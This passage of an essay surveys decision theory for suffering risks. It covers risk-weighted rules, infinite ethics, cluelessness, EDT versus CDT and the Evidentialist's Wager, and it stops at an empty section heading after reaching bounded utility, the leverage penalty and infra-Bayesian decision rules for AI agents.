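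Buchak's rule, in its ordinary cautious form, can avoid infinite values that come from gains, but not those that come from losses. If Russell's first coin game benefited people instead of making them suffer, its expected value would be infinite, but someone with the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*² would value it at 3. The original game remains infinitely bad for that person, because caution makes bad outcomes count for more. For the same reason, a cautious enough risk function makes the Aquila game infinitely bad instead of undefined. Wilkinson mentions a modified rule that treats gains and losses in opposite ways, but expects supporters of Buchak's rule to find the change ad hoc.

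He does not endorse this solution. People usually form their attitudes to risk by thinking about simple cases, and it would be odd to choose one because a cosmological model leaves some expected values undefined. The attitude would also lose its justification if the universe turned out not to create this problem. Someone who already has a bounded view of value avoids the problem, since every possible gamble then has a finite expected value.

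### Infinite worlds

The futures considered so far have all been finite, but the universe may be infinite. In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), Bostrom points out that modern cosmology allows for infinitely many happy and infinitely many unhappy people. On the total view, such a world contains infinite positive value and infinite negative value, and no choice that affects only a finite number of people can change either amount. It would then seem to make no difference whether anyone causes or prevents an s-risk.

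Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that this problem has a fairly simple solution when people's effects are finite. They use the Sum of Differences principle, which compares two worlds by adding up the differences between them at each place (or for each person) instead of comparing their totals. Suppose an endless row of planets alternates between a value of +1 and −1. This world has no definite total, because adding the planets in pairs gives 0, while adding two +1 planets for each −1 planet gives infinity. But if someone raises one planet from −1 to +1 and changes nothing else, the differences add up to 2, so the world is better by 2.

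Tarsney and Wilkinson find that almost every serious proposal for comparing infinite worlds implies this principle. They extend it to uncertain choices by summing differences in probability as well. A galaxy full of torture is then just as bad in an infinite universe as in a finite one. The principle gives no answer when a choice makes infinitely many places better and infinitely many worse, which they consider improbable but possible.

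Ord's approach assigns values to infinite worlds using the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite quantities that follow the usual rules of arithmetic. If ω is the value of an endless series of ones, an endless series of twos is worth 2ω, and replacing a single one with a zero lowers the value to ω − 1. Ord compares a universe in which 99% of the people on every planet are happy and 1% are miserable with one in which the percentages are reversed. Ordinary infinities would not distinguish between them, but if every planet has 100 people, with lives worth +1 or −1, the first universe is worth 98ω and the second −98ω.

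Ord also applies the method to gambles. The Agnesi game again has an expected value of zero, and a skewed Aquila game has an infinite value proportional to the skew. A 60% chance of a good future is therefore about twice as valuable as a 55% chance. This comparison would be impossible if both were just worth "infinity".

Some sums still have no definite sign. The series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has running totals of 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. Its hyperreal value is about ω/2 if ω counts as odd and −ω/2 if ω counts as even. Which one it counts as is a matter of convention, set by the choice of an "ultrafilter", a rule for deciding which infinite sets of positions in a series matter. Ord prefers to call such a sum indeterminate.

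In Forethought's draft on the Saturation View, MacAskill uses this series to argue against Ord. He compares a world whose generations alternate between flourishing and suffering, both growing in this pattern, with a world that contains only good lives and is worth about ω/10. The second seems clearly better, but the hyperreal method cannot rank them because the first could count as either ω/2 or −ω/2. The Saturation View, on which more experiences of the same kind add less and less value, can rank the second world higher if the good experiences in both are equally varied.

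MacAskill also objects that hyperreal totals depend on how people are arranged in space. In an infinite universe of happy planets, moving all the planets 1% closer together raises the value within any large sphere by about 3%. The hyperreal total then rises by an infinite amount, which would outweigh any finite amount of added torture. Ord accepts that his method needs a fixed starting point in space, which physics does not supply, and that much more work is needed before it could apply to a realistic universe.

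A bounded view avoids these difficulties because it gives every world a finite value. But the "cheap suffering" problem is worst in an infinite universe. According to Tarsney and Wilkinson, some leading cosmological theories imply that the universe contains infinitely many near-duplicates of everything on Earth. There would then already be infinitely many instances of every kind of suffering, so on the simplest version of the Saturation View, adding a galaxy full of torture would not make the world worse.

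MacAskill leans toward using hyperreals to break such ties. The new torture would then make the world worse by an infinitely small amount, which would still depend on what exists elsewhere. With the toy function *x*/(*x* + 1), new suffering counts only a quarter as much if its kind is twice as common elsewhere.

Ord's approach has an advantage for someone worried about s-risks, because added suffering keeps its full weight. But it also leads to fanaticism, since any chance of an infinite harm, however small the chance, outweighs every finite harm. Ord suspects the remedy is to limit how much morality can demand of people, not to change the values. Such a limit might excuse someone who declines a ruinous sacrifice, but it would not make declining the better choice.

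### A range of probabilities

Even if every sum has an answer, people may be unable to say which numbers to put into it. In the earlier formula, the value of survival is *p* − *qx*, where a terrible future is *x* times as bad as a good one is good. If *p* is 30% and *x* is 10, someone who considers any *q* from 0.5% to 5% reasonable gets values from 0.25 to −0.2. If *x* could also be anywhere from 5 to 20, the range widens to between 0.275 and −0.7.

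Some philosophers think a rational person in this position should have imprecise probabilities, meaning a range of probabilities with no best guess within it. This has the same structure as Thornley's imprecise exchange rates, but the uncertainty is about what will happen rather than how much weight to give suffering. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), Mogensen combines this idea with the maximality rule, which permits any option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the range. With the numbers above, the rule permits a person either to work to prevent extinction or to decline. Both options remain permissible even if one of them gains a small guaranteed benefit, because the range is so wide.

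Mogensen argues that many rankings of charitable priorities conflict with these assumptions, because the indirect effects of any action are overwhelmingly important and very hard to foresee. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Suppose one charity saves children's lives and another grants the wishes of sick children. The first looks far better, but saving lives may also affect population growth, politics and technology for centuries. If those effects are much larger than the direct ones and could plausibly be good or bad, it may be permissible to donate to either charity.

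Some comparisons hold even when *q* is imprecise. Moving one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to extinction is worth 0.01*x*, or 0.1 when *x* is 10, for any *q* in the range. This seems to favor direct work on s-risks over work on survival, although real projects don't have guaranteed effects. If a campaign against permanent tyranny could lower *q* by one percentage point or, through a backlash, raise it by 0.2 points, its value ranges from 0.1 to −0.02, so it again has no definite sign.

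### Futures nobody has thought of

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that the problem is more fundamental than vague probabilities. People cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter, a limitation DiGiovanni calls "unawareness". A list of possible futures will be incomplete, and its entries will be rough descriptions that each cover countless different worlds.

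DiGiovanni therefore replaces expected value with a range of values that allows for these gaps, and concludes that the range for any given strategy is too wide to compare it with the alternatives. Intuition does not help, because people have no reason to trust that their hunches about a strategy's overall effects accurately account for things they have never considered. DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to attempts to reduce s-risks as well as attempts to prevent extinction. It does not mean that all strategies are equally good. *Should you go with your best guess?* describes the possibility that people have no reason to consider most interventions good, bad or precisely neutral in expectation for the far future.

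Not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance, so it doesn't support the natural reply that they cancel out and we can decide using the known ones. A person who learns of one unexpected danger in a plan, for example, has some reason to suspect others of the same kind.

A commenter replied more modestly to DiGiovanni that some rules of thumb could still be slightly better than others in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that "slightly better in expectation" does not make sense here, because the range of possible values is too wide for a small advantage in the known effects to settle which rule is better. This is right if the range is that wide. The disagreement is thus largely about how much ignorance should widen the range, which the argument does not measure. DiGiovanni restated the case and invited further criticism in *Cluelessness*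 (2026).

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues against using a range at all. People adopt ranges because any single number, such as 2% for *q*, seems arbitrary, but the ends of a range are arbitrary too. In the example with *p* = 30% and *x* = 10, survival has negative value only if *q* is above 3%. Someone whose range ends at 2.9% must favor survival, while someone whose range ends at 3.1% may choose either way, and no evidence about the far future could justify that difference.

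Carr proposes instead that people be uncertain about which probabilities their evidence supports, and shows that this amounts to a kind of precise view. A person who is equally confident in 0.5% and 5% could use the average, 2.75%, which makes survival worth 0.025. That restores a definite answer, but a shift of a quarter of a percentage point in *q* would erase it.

Others think the case for cluelessness is, if anything, understated. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues that Mogensen leaves out some of the things people know least about, such as what aliens would do with the space humanity does not settle. Brauner and Grosse-Holz included that question in their estimate, but nobody has direct evidence about the answer.

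## Evidential and causal decision theory in a large universe

Nobody can observe what distant civilizations do, but a person's own choices may be evidence about it. If many people in the universe reason alike, someone who decides to take a gamble learns that others are probably taking similar ones. Philosophers disagree about whether this should affect the decision. The expected value formula doesn't settle the matter, because it multiplies each outcome's value by a probability without specifying which one.

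*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) introduces the disagreement with a case called Moral Newcomb, adapted from Newcomb's problem. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B contains either ten doses or none. A person may take box B alone or both boxes. A highly reliable predictor has already guessed what the person will do. She put ten doses in box B if she expected the person to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The table shows the number of lives saved.

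| Choice | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 11 | 1 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each outcome of an act by its probability given that the person chooses that act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only box B is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 lives. EDT therefore favors taking only box B, by 8.8 lives.

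Causal decision theory (CDT) weighs outcomes by the probability that the act would cause them. The choice cannot change what is already in box B. Whether that box is full or empty, taking both boxes saves exactly one more life than taking only box B, so CDT favors taking both.

More decision theorists accept CDT than EDT, but CDT has awkward implications too. *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, an EA Forum post, describes a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Someone must choose between two bets on the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause them to take Bet 2. Bet 1 pays $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 pays $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 does better either way, so Ahmed argues that CDT recommends it. But the proposition is false if they take Bet 1 and true if they take Bet 2, so they would lose $1 with Bet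 1 and win $1 with Bet 2. A commenter on the post replies that a causal decision theorist could take Bet 2, since taking it makes the proposition true.

Another common argument for EDT is that people who follow it make more money on average in Newcomb's problem. Weatherson (2024) replies in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that for almost any two theories there are cases in which one does better than the other, and he describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

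### Why correlated agents raise the stakes

Suppose a hundred exact copies of the person are scattered across the universe, each with their own pair of boxes. On EDT, taking only box B is evidence that all the copies do the same, so 880 more lives are at stake in the choice. On CDT, only one life is still at stake, because the choice has no effect elsewhere.

Correlated agents are agents whose choices are evidence about one another because they reason alike. They need not be copies. If one person's choice raises the probability that a stranger takes one box by one percentage point, it adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes on EDT. A thousand such strangers add 88 lives. This matters only to someone who cares what happens to distant people, since a selfish person has no reason to care whether even their own copies find full boxes.

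### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues argue that altruists who are unsure which theory is right should usually act as EDT recommends, even if they think CDT is much more likely to be correct. The argument has three premises:

1. **Hedging:** a person who is unsure between decision theories should consider how much is at stake on each, as well as how probable each is.
2. **Comparison:** EDT and CDT measure stakes in the same units.
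3. **Correlation:** there are enough correlated agents to make the stakes much higher on EDT.

One argument for hedging uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which box A is certain to be empty and box B may contain $1 million. Under CDT, taking both boxes is exactly as good as taking only box B, since box A adds nothing. Under EDT, taking only box B is better by $980,000. Someone who is 90% confident in CDT therefore loses nothing under CDT by taking only box B, and avoids a large loss under EDT. It seems clear that they should take only box B, even if CDT is correct.

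In another argument, a book from the year 10,000 reveals the correct decision theory and costs $5. In Moral Newcomb, both theories imply that buying it is a waste, because each already recommends an option and paying first only makes that option worse. But with lives at stake, not buying the book seems reckless. This suggests that people ought to take their uncertainty about decision theory into account.

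The second premise avoids most of the difficulties of comparing value across rival moral theories. EDT and CDT can assign the same value to every outcome, since they differ only in which probabilities they use. A life saved is worth the same under both, so 8.8 lives saved under EDT can be compared directly with one life saved under CDT.

The third premise then requires few correlated agents. Suppose a person has 1% confidence in EDT and 99% in CDT. Without any correlated agents, the confidence-weighted advantage of one-boxing on EDT is 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives, and that of two-boxing on CDT is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives. The stakes on EDT would have to be 11.25 times as high to make up the difference. If each correlated agent is one percentage point more likely to take one box when the person does, 1,025 agents are enough (1 + 0.01 × 1,025 = 11.25). Bostrom estimated that a long future on Earth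 would contain 10^16 lives, so even if only one future person in a trillion faced such a choice, there would be 10,000 of them.

According to MacAskill and colleagues, the argument also works for someone unsure whether to accept CDT or functional decision theory (FDT), which says that an agent should consider the logical connections between its decision and others' decisions. FDT also conflicts with CDT in some cases and can take into account the choices of similar agents elsewhere. But *ECL potential objections and FAQ* notes that FDT has no clear formal definition, and that it is uncertain whether it covers agents who are similar but not identical. If it covers only exact copies, far fewer agents would count.

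### Objections to the wager

Hedging leads to a regress. Someone who is unsure between EDT and CDT needs a rule for dealing with that uncertainty, but may be unsure about the rule too, and so on. One candidate rule is to follow the theory one considers most probable, which would mean not hedging. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume it has a solution.

The wager can also become a form of fanaticism about decision theories. If someone has only one-in-a-billion confidence in EDT, the argument needs about 11 billion weakly correlated agents to work, and a large universe could easily contain that many. In an infinite universe, any confidence above zero would be enough. People who reject arguments based on tiny probabilities of enormous harm because the calculations seem absurd have the same reason to reject this version of the wager. This objection doesn't apply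 to someone who gives EDT a substantial probability.

Some agents may be anti-correlated, tending to take both boxes when the person takes one. If there were exactly as many of them as correlated agents, their effects would cancel out. If they were in the majority, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes would be high. MacAskill and colleagues think correlated agents are probably more common, because each person is an example of an agent who reasons as they do and has no particular reason to think they are special.

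Another problem arises when agents make the same choice but have opposite aims. In another example from the paper, box A contains $10,000 for a good charity, and box B may contain $20,000. The person has an evil twin who always makes the same choice, with half as much money at stake. The twin gives to an "anti-charity" that cancels out donations dollar for dollar. Without the twin, one-boxing has an advantage of $9,600 on EDT. The twin halves this to $4,800, which is less than the $10,000 advantage of two-boxing on CDT. MacAskill and colleagues use the case to show that their way of comparing stakes doesn't automatically favor EDT. They add that with many correlated agents, it would be a striking coincidence if the good and evil ones nearly balanced.

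This last answer is too quick, because EDT depends on what the person expects. Someone who has no idea which kind is more common could expect a balance of zero even if the true balance is far from zero. A better answer is that most agents who reason alike probably have somewhat similar values. Evolution, for instance, is likely to produce many creatures that dislike suffering and few that want to maximize it.

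Infinite worlds cause another difficulty, because infinitely many copies would save infinitely many lives whether they took one box or both. MacAskill and colleagues therefore compare the expected value of each option within larger and larger regions around the person. One-boxing is better if its expected value is higher in every region beyond a certain size. On this method, the stakes under EDT grow without limit as the regions expand, while the stakes under CDT stay the same.

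A serious objection to the method is that it conflicts with the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both. If we rearrange the people in a world so that those whom anti-correlated agents would save are nearby and the rest are far away, two-boxing can come out better, although nobody's welfare has changed. But Pareto, together with other plausible assumptions, implies that a great many infinite worlds can't be compared. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that people who want to avoid this incomparability will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

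### Correlated agents with other values

EDT can also give an altruist a reason to help correlated agents who have different aims. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that people should cooperate in this way with distant agents they can never meet. The idea is now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

Suppose one civilization wants only to reduce suffering and another wants only to create happiness. Each can use its resources to produce 10 units of what it wants, or compromise and produce 7 units of what each wants. On CDT, each should pursue its own aim, because that gets it 3 more units than compromising, whatever the other does. But if their choices always match, each gets 10 units when both pursue their own aims and 14 when both compromise (7 from each civilization), so EDT recommends compromise.

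Someone who works on s-risks might therefore favor projects that also appeal to people with other values. Jim's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* argues that such a person should not change her priorities. To gain from cooperating, she would have to know what the agents correlated with her value, how common each set of values is and how to help. Jim also thinks that a small difference in mood, or in how someone hears an argument, could break the correlation. Two agents whose choices are correlated probably have a similar origin, and so are likely to share values. DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which people are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values.

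If this is right, it weakens the case for compromise but not the case for the wager. Under EDT, agents who share Alice's values raise the stakes of her choice without giving her a reason to change her aims. Fragile correlation reduces the number of agents who count, but the wager can work with very few of them if the universe is large enough.

### Whether an evidentialist can be risk-averse

Evidential reasoning also bears on the risk aversion discussed earlier. Buchak noted that even a cautious person may accept a thousand gambles of a kind that they would refuse to take once. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that on EDT every moral choice is like the thousand gambles, because many correlated agents face similar choices.

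In his example, a person can save one life for certain or take a gamble with a 1/37 chance of saving 38 lives (the chance of one particular number on a roulette wheel). The gamble has the higher expected value, 38/37 or about 1.03 lives. Wilkinson considers two ways of being cautious:

- **Square-root utility:** four times as many lives count only twice as much. The gamble is then worth √38/37 = 0.17, against 1 for the certain rescue.
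- **Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*²:** the chance of an improvement counts for its square. The gamble is then worth 38/37² = 0.028, again against 1.

Now suppose that *n* people either all take the gamble, with independent results, or all save one life for certain. The table shows, for each approach, how many lives saved for certain would be as good as the *n* gambles.

| Number of people | Total if all choose the certain rescue | Value of the gambles with square-root utility | Value of the gambles with *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
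|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,018 | 917 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,261 | 9,923 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 102,693 | 101,603 |

The gambles become better at about 360 people with square-root utility, and at about 16,500 with *r*(*p*) = *p*². So 1,000 people is enough for square-root utility but not for *r*(*p*) = *p*², although Wilkinson suggests it is enough for both.

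The larger figure follows from an approximation. If a single gamble has a standard deviation of *σ* and an expected-value advantage of *d*, the total advantage of *n* gambles is *nd*. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the deduction for risk is about *σ*√(*n*/π), which grows more slowly, so the gambles are better once *n* exceeds *σ*²/(π*d*²). Here *σ*² is about 38 and *d* is 1/37, which gives about 16,500.

A smaller advantage or a lower chance of success quickly raises the number of repetitions needed. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. He says that 11 repetitions are enough with *r*(*p*) = *p*², but the same formula gives about 320,000. These corrections don't refute the argument, since a large universe could contain far more than 320,000 correlated agents.

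The argument also works when the correlation is weak. Suppose each of the others is about equally likely to choose either option, and one person's choice shifts that probability by one percentage point. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², about 8,000 others are then enough. This is fewer than before because many of them will gamble anyway, so the total is already uncertain and a few more gambles add little to its spread. Anti-correlated agents reduce the advantage of the gamble, but the argument still works if they are a minority.

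Some attitudes to risk persist in a finite universe, however many times a gamble is repeated. For example, past gains and losses don't affect whether a person with an exponential utility function is willing to gamble. If such a person refuses a gamble once, they will also refuse any finite number of independent repetitions of it.

Wilkinson's strongest conclusion therefore concerns an infinite universe. If infinitely many correlated agents gamble, the average result is certain to approach the expected value. In large enough regions, the total from the gambles will then exceed the total from the certain rescues and remain ahead as the regions grow. One outcome is thus certain to be better than the other, and even the most cautious person prefers a certain improvement. (When two options have exactly the same expected value, neither pulls ahead for good, and this reasoning doesn't rank them.)

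Wilkinson argues that a person needn't be sure the universe is infinite. A 1% or even 0.1% chance is enough unless their attitude to risk is extreme, because an infinite gain outweighs any finite loss. This part of the argument will not convince people who reject fanaticism, though Wilkinson thinks the probability of an infinite universe is actually much higher.

### What remains of caution about terrible futures

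Wilkinson's paper on the long run defends risk aversion against the argument that people face many gambles over a lifetime, partly on the grounds that some of the most important choices arise only once. Buchak made the same point about humanity's future. On EDT, however, even a choice about humanity's whole future can be one of many across civilizations, so the risks can average out.

In an earlier example, survival had a 60% chance of a future worth 100 and a 1% chance of one worth −1,000, for an expected value of 50. With *r*(*p*) = *p*³, its risk-weighted value was −8.1, so a very cautious person preferred extinction. If 10,000 correlated civilizations face the same choice with independent results, the risk-weighted value of survival rises to about 49 per civilization, which removes almost all of the deduction for risk.

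For a person who counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness, survival instead has an expected value of −40, and ten thousand civilizations make it −400,000. More generally, *n* similar civilizations change the formula *pG* − *wqB* to *n*(*pG* − *wqB*), which has the same sign. An evidentialist altruist can therefore lose risk aversion as a reason to give the worst case extra weight, but keeps every reason based on how bad suffering is.

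The fear of making no difference also weakens. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* observes that actions unlikely to achieve anything locally can become likely to make a large difference across many worlds. Suppose a donation has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. If ten million correlated donors give to similar projects with independent results, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.99%. Someone who had rejected work on s-risks because it was too unlikely to succeed would have less reason to reject it.

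### Risks that civilizations share

All these results depend on independence, which is doubtful for s-risks. The same commenter points out that correlated agents are likely to have similar biases, and that making advanced AI safe is probably about as difficult for one civilization as for another. The answer to whether digital minds can suffer may also be the same everywhere. If one civilization fills space with software, wrongly believing that the software feels nothing, others that reason the same way may make the same mistake.

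The table returns to the example with *r*(*p*) = *p*³ and assumes a very large number of civilizations.

| What the civilizations share | Risk-weighted value of survival, per civilization |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 |
| The 1% risk of a terrible future | 29 |
| All the risks | −8 |

In the middle row, there is a 1% chance that every civilization's future will be terrible. Otherwise, good and neutral futures average about 60.6 per civilization, and the risk-weighted value is −1,000 + 0.99³ × 1,060.6 = 29. In the last row, the civilizations all succeed or fail together, so adding more of them doesn't reduce the risk.

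Wilkinson answers that results can average out even when they are not independent, as long as the correlation between them approaches zero as the distance between them grows. He thinks it is plausible that an outcome here is almost no evidence about outcomes extremely far away. This seems right about local luck, such as whether a particular rescue attempt succeeds, but not about general facts of physics or consciousness, which would be just as relevant in a distant galaxy. An evidentialist can therefore still be cautious about the possibility that every civilization is making the same terrible mistake.

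### Additive value and caution about each person

The argument also assumes that good and bad things count equally wherever they happen and that their value adds up. If distant events counted for much less, correlated agents far away would hardly matter, but Wilkinson finds such discounting hard to defend. He expects other plausible views of value to give similar results, since even the average view is almost additive in a large universe.

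Additive value isn't quite enough, however. Wilkinson also applies the risk function to the prospects for everyone's total welfare. As Mogensen's objection to Pettigrew showed, a person could instead apply it to each individual's prospects and then add up the results. In the drowning example with *r*(*p*) = *p*², each of the 38 people has a 1/37 chance of rescue, which counts as 1/1,369. Together, their chances count as about 0.028, compared with 1 for the person whose rescue is certain.

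A million repetitions change these figures to about 28,000 and a million, so the certain rescues remain better. Averaging across the universe makes no difference here, because each individual still has only a 1/37 chance of rescue. So someone who is cautious on behalf of each possible victim can accept EDT and still give a small risk of torture more weight than its probability. This caution also has the problems that Mogensen found in choices that affect who will exist, and nearly every choice about the far future affects who will exist.

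## Decision rules proposed for artificial agents

The designer of an artificial agent has to write down a decision rule in advance, whereas a person can make many of these choices case by case. The agent may then keep applying the rule even when the numbers become absurd. Many of the rules in this literature are for idealized agents that no computer could run, but mathematicians can prove results about these agents.

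An agent that knows nothing about its environment needs starting probabilities for its hypotheses. In a standard proposal from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, each hypothesis is a computer program that produces the agent's observations. Each additional bit (a 0 or 1) halves a program's probability, so a 20-bit program starts at about one in a million.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) explains why penalizing hypotheses for complexity cannot stop enormous stakes from dominating expected value, a problem he named Pascal's mugging in 2007. Suppose a mugger threatens to torture 10^100 people. If the whole story, including the mugger's powers and motives, takes at least 332 bits to specify, its probability is at most about 10^−100, and the expected number of victims is at most about one. Now suppose the mugger threatens 10^(10^100) people. The story would need more than 10^100 bits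 to bring the expected number of victims back down to about one, but a very short program can generate the larger number, so the story is hardly longer than before.

Pascal's mugging arises only for numbers large enough to outweigh the complexity penalty. Yudkowsky points out that the visible universe has about 10^80 atoms, and that the stakes in hypotheses about ordinary physics are too small to outweigh the penalty. The largest populations in the s-risk literature, such as 10^52 lives, are also far too small. A person can therefore dismiss the mugger and still take s-risks seriously. A simplicity-based agent cannot dismiss the mugger's larger numbers so easily, because it gives some probability to every universe that a program can describe.

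### De Blanc's theorem

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that such an agent's expected utilities are undefined if its utility function is computable and has no limit. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly. For harms, the proof runs roughly as follows:

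1. The agent gives every computable environment a probability above zero, and a program can calculate a minimum for each one. For example, the *n*th environment on a list might have a probability of at least 2^−*n*.
2. Harm has no limit, and for any number, a program can find a series of observations that is at least that bad.
3. Let *B*(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs on a list prints before it stops. However fast a computable function grows, *B*(*n*) exceeds it for infinitely many values of *n*. Otherwise some computable function *f* would always be at least as large as *B*. One could then write a program that works out its own position *m* on the list and prints *f*(*m*) + 1, which is more than *B*(*m*). But *B*(*m*) is by definition at least as large as anything program *m* prints.
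4. For each *n*, take the program that prints *B*(*n*) and turn it into an environment that contains at least that much harm. The probability of this environment is at least 1/*g*(*n*), where *g* is a computable function.
5. For infinitely many values of *n*, *B*(*n*) is larger than *g*(*n*), so the harm multiplied by its probability is at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't settle on a finite total.

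More evidence does not help, because De Blanc chooses environments that match everything the agent has observed so far. Those observations only rule out other environments, so the chosen ones never become less probable.

If utility has no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. If it has only an upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is minus infinity. A designer who wants an agent to be especially careful about suffering might limit the value of happiness but not the badness of suffering. This agent would have no reason to prefer preventing torture to causing it, because both policies would have an expected utility of minus infinity.

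Wilkinson's argument that the future has no defined expected value relied on a model of space settlement that a skeptic could reject. De Blanc's theorem depends only on the agent's starting probabilities and its utility function. Shrinking large values, for example by taking their fourth root, solved Wilkinson's problem but not De Blanc's, because the fourth root or logarithm of an unlimited quantity is still unlimited.

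### Bounded utility

De Blanc lists several possible ways to avoid divergent expected utilities. The agent's utility could depend on facts beyond its own observations, in which case De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply, although the expected utility might still diverge. The designer could also choose a utility function that no program can compute, or exclude some computable environments from consideration. De Blanc calls a bounded utility function the simplest approach, because it guarantees that every expected utility is finite.

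*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models populations of AI programs whose fitness converges to a maximum. If average utility is bounded and varies continuously with fitness, expected utility also converges. Without those assumptions, even a small chance of a single catastrophic program could send expected utility to minus infinity.

Forethought has proposed making AI systems risk-averse by giving them diminishing marginal utility. Such systems could still maximize expected utility, but they would avoid de Blanc's problem only if their utility were also bounded. A lower bound on utility then brings back the "cheap suffering" problem.

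### The leverage penalty

Another response is to lower the probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that hypotheses on which one person controls the fate of a great many others should be improbable for that reason. If *N* people exist, only a few can be in a position to decide what happens to the rest, so the chance that any particular person is one of them is roughly 1/*N*. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a leverage penalty. It cancels the stakes exactly, because a 1/*N* chance of affecting *N* people means affecting one person in expectation.

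The penalty alone does not make the sum converge, since every possible value of *N* would still add about 1 to the total. Yudkowsky therefore combines it with the simplicity penalty. A hypothesis of *k* bits then contributes about

2^−*k* × (1/*N*) × *N* = 2^−*k*,

and these contributions should add up to a finite number. This is a proposal with a supporting calculation, not a theorem.

A penalty on the prior probability of hypotheses that put vast numbers of lives at stake can make an agent unable to learn that such a hypothesis is true. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, and his victim still refuses to believe that 10^(10^100) lives are at stake. A lifetime of sensory evidence could favor one hypothesis over another by a factor of at most about 10^(10^26), which is far too little to overcome the penalty. The victim would also have to reject a simple,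 well-confirmed theory of dark energy if it implied that humanity's descendants could create that many people.

Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the person can still react sensibly. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger's story is true than if it is false, seeing it raises the story's probability from 1/*N* to a billion/*N*. Paying five dollars then saves a billion lives in expectation, whatever *N* is. But Yudkowsky is uneasy that the person pays while still practically certain that the mugger is lying, and he called the whole problem "wide-open".

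The leverage penalty is much less of an obstacle when the stakes are the size of the visible universe. Suppose the hundred billion humans who have ever lived could determine the fate of 10^80 future centuries of life. Yudkowsky puts the starting probability of being in such a position at about 10^−68, which 226 bits of evidence can overcome. Human eyes deliver about a million bits per second, and almost everything a person sees is evidence of living on Earth at an early date. The penalty is therefore no reason to ignore s-risks, unless most people with such experiences are living in simulations. It is also based on the number of people affected, not how long they suffer, so it would have to use moments of experience instead to deal with a threat to torture one person for 10^(10^100) years.

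### Worst-case choice over a set of hypotheses

The theories so far assume that the truth is one of the agent's hypotheses. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why this fails for an agent that is part of the world it predicts. The agent has to be more complex than any of its hypotheses to work with them, so none of them can fully describe a world that contains the agent.

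Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy propose infra-Bayesianism in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. It allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to the distributions themselves. The agent calculates each act's expected value under every distribution in the set and chooses the act whose lowest expected value is highest.

Suppose an AI can either settle space or stay on Earth. Settling space has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and some chance of leading to a terrible future worth −1,000. Otherwise it is worth nothing. The AI considers two hypotheses about the chance of the terrible future, 1% and 8%. Staying on Earth is worth 5 under both.

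| Act | If the chance is 1% | If the chance is 8% | Average with equal confidence | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle space | 50 | −20 | 15 | −20 |
| Stay on Earth | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that is equally confident in the two hypotheses gives the terrible future a weight of 4.5%, the average of 1% and 8%, and settles space. The worst-case rule uses the higher estimate, 8%, so the agent stays on Earth. This rule still takes probability into account, whereas an agent that looked only at the worst possible outcome would score settling space at −1,000 even if that outcome had a one-in-a-billion chance. The worst-case rule also differs from Buchak's, which gives bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known.

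In this example, the AI stays on Earth whenever the highest probability in the set is above 5.5%. Carr objected that the ends of a range of probabilities are arbitrary. That objection is more serious here, because the choice depends only on the upper end.

The full theory is less pessimistic than this example suggests, because an agent can spread ordinary probabilities over several such sets. Suppose it gives a 10% chance to the future being worth −1,000 whatever the agent does. That lowers each act's score by 100, so it cannot change which act is better. Under a pure worst-case rule, the two acts would tie at −1,000.

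Supporters of the worst-case rule point to a guarantee that if the true environment fits one of the agent's sets, and the agent can learn which, then in the long run it does at least as well as the minimum guaranteed for that set. This is a strong reason to use the rule when the agent can recover from its mistakes, but a much weaker one when a single choice might lock in a terrible future and leave the agent no chance to learn.

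### Death or ignorance

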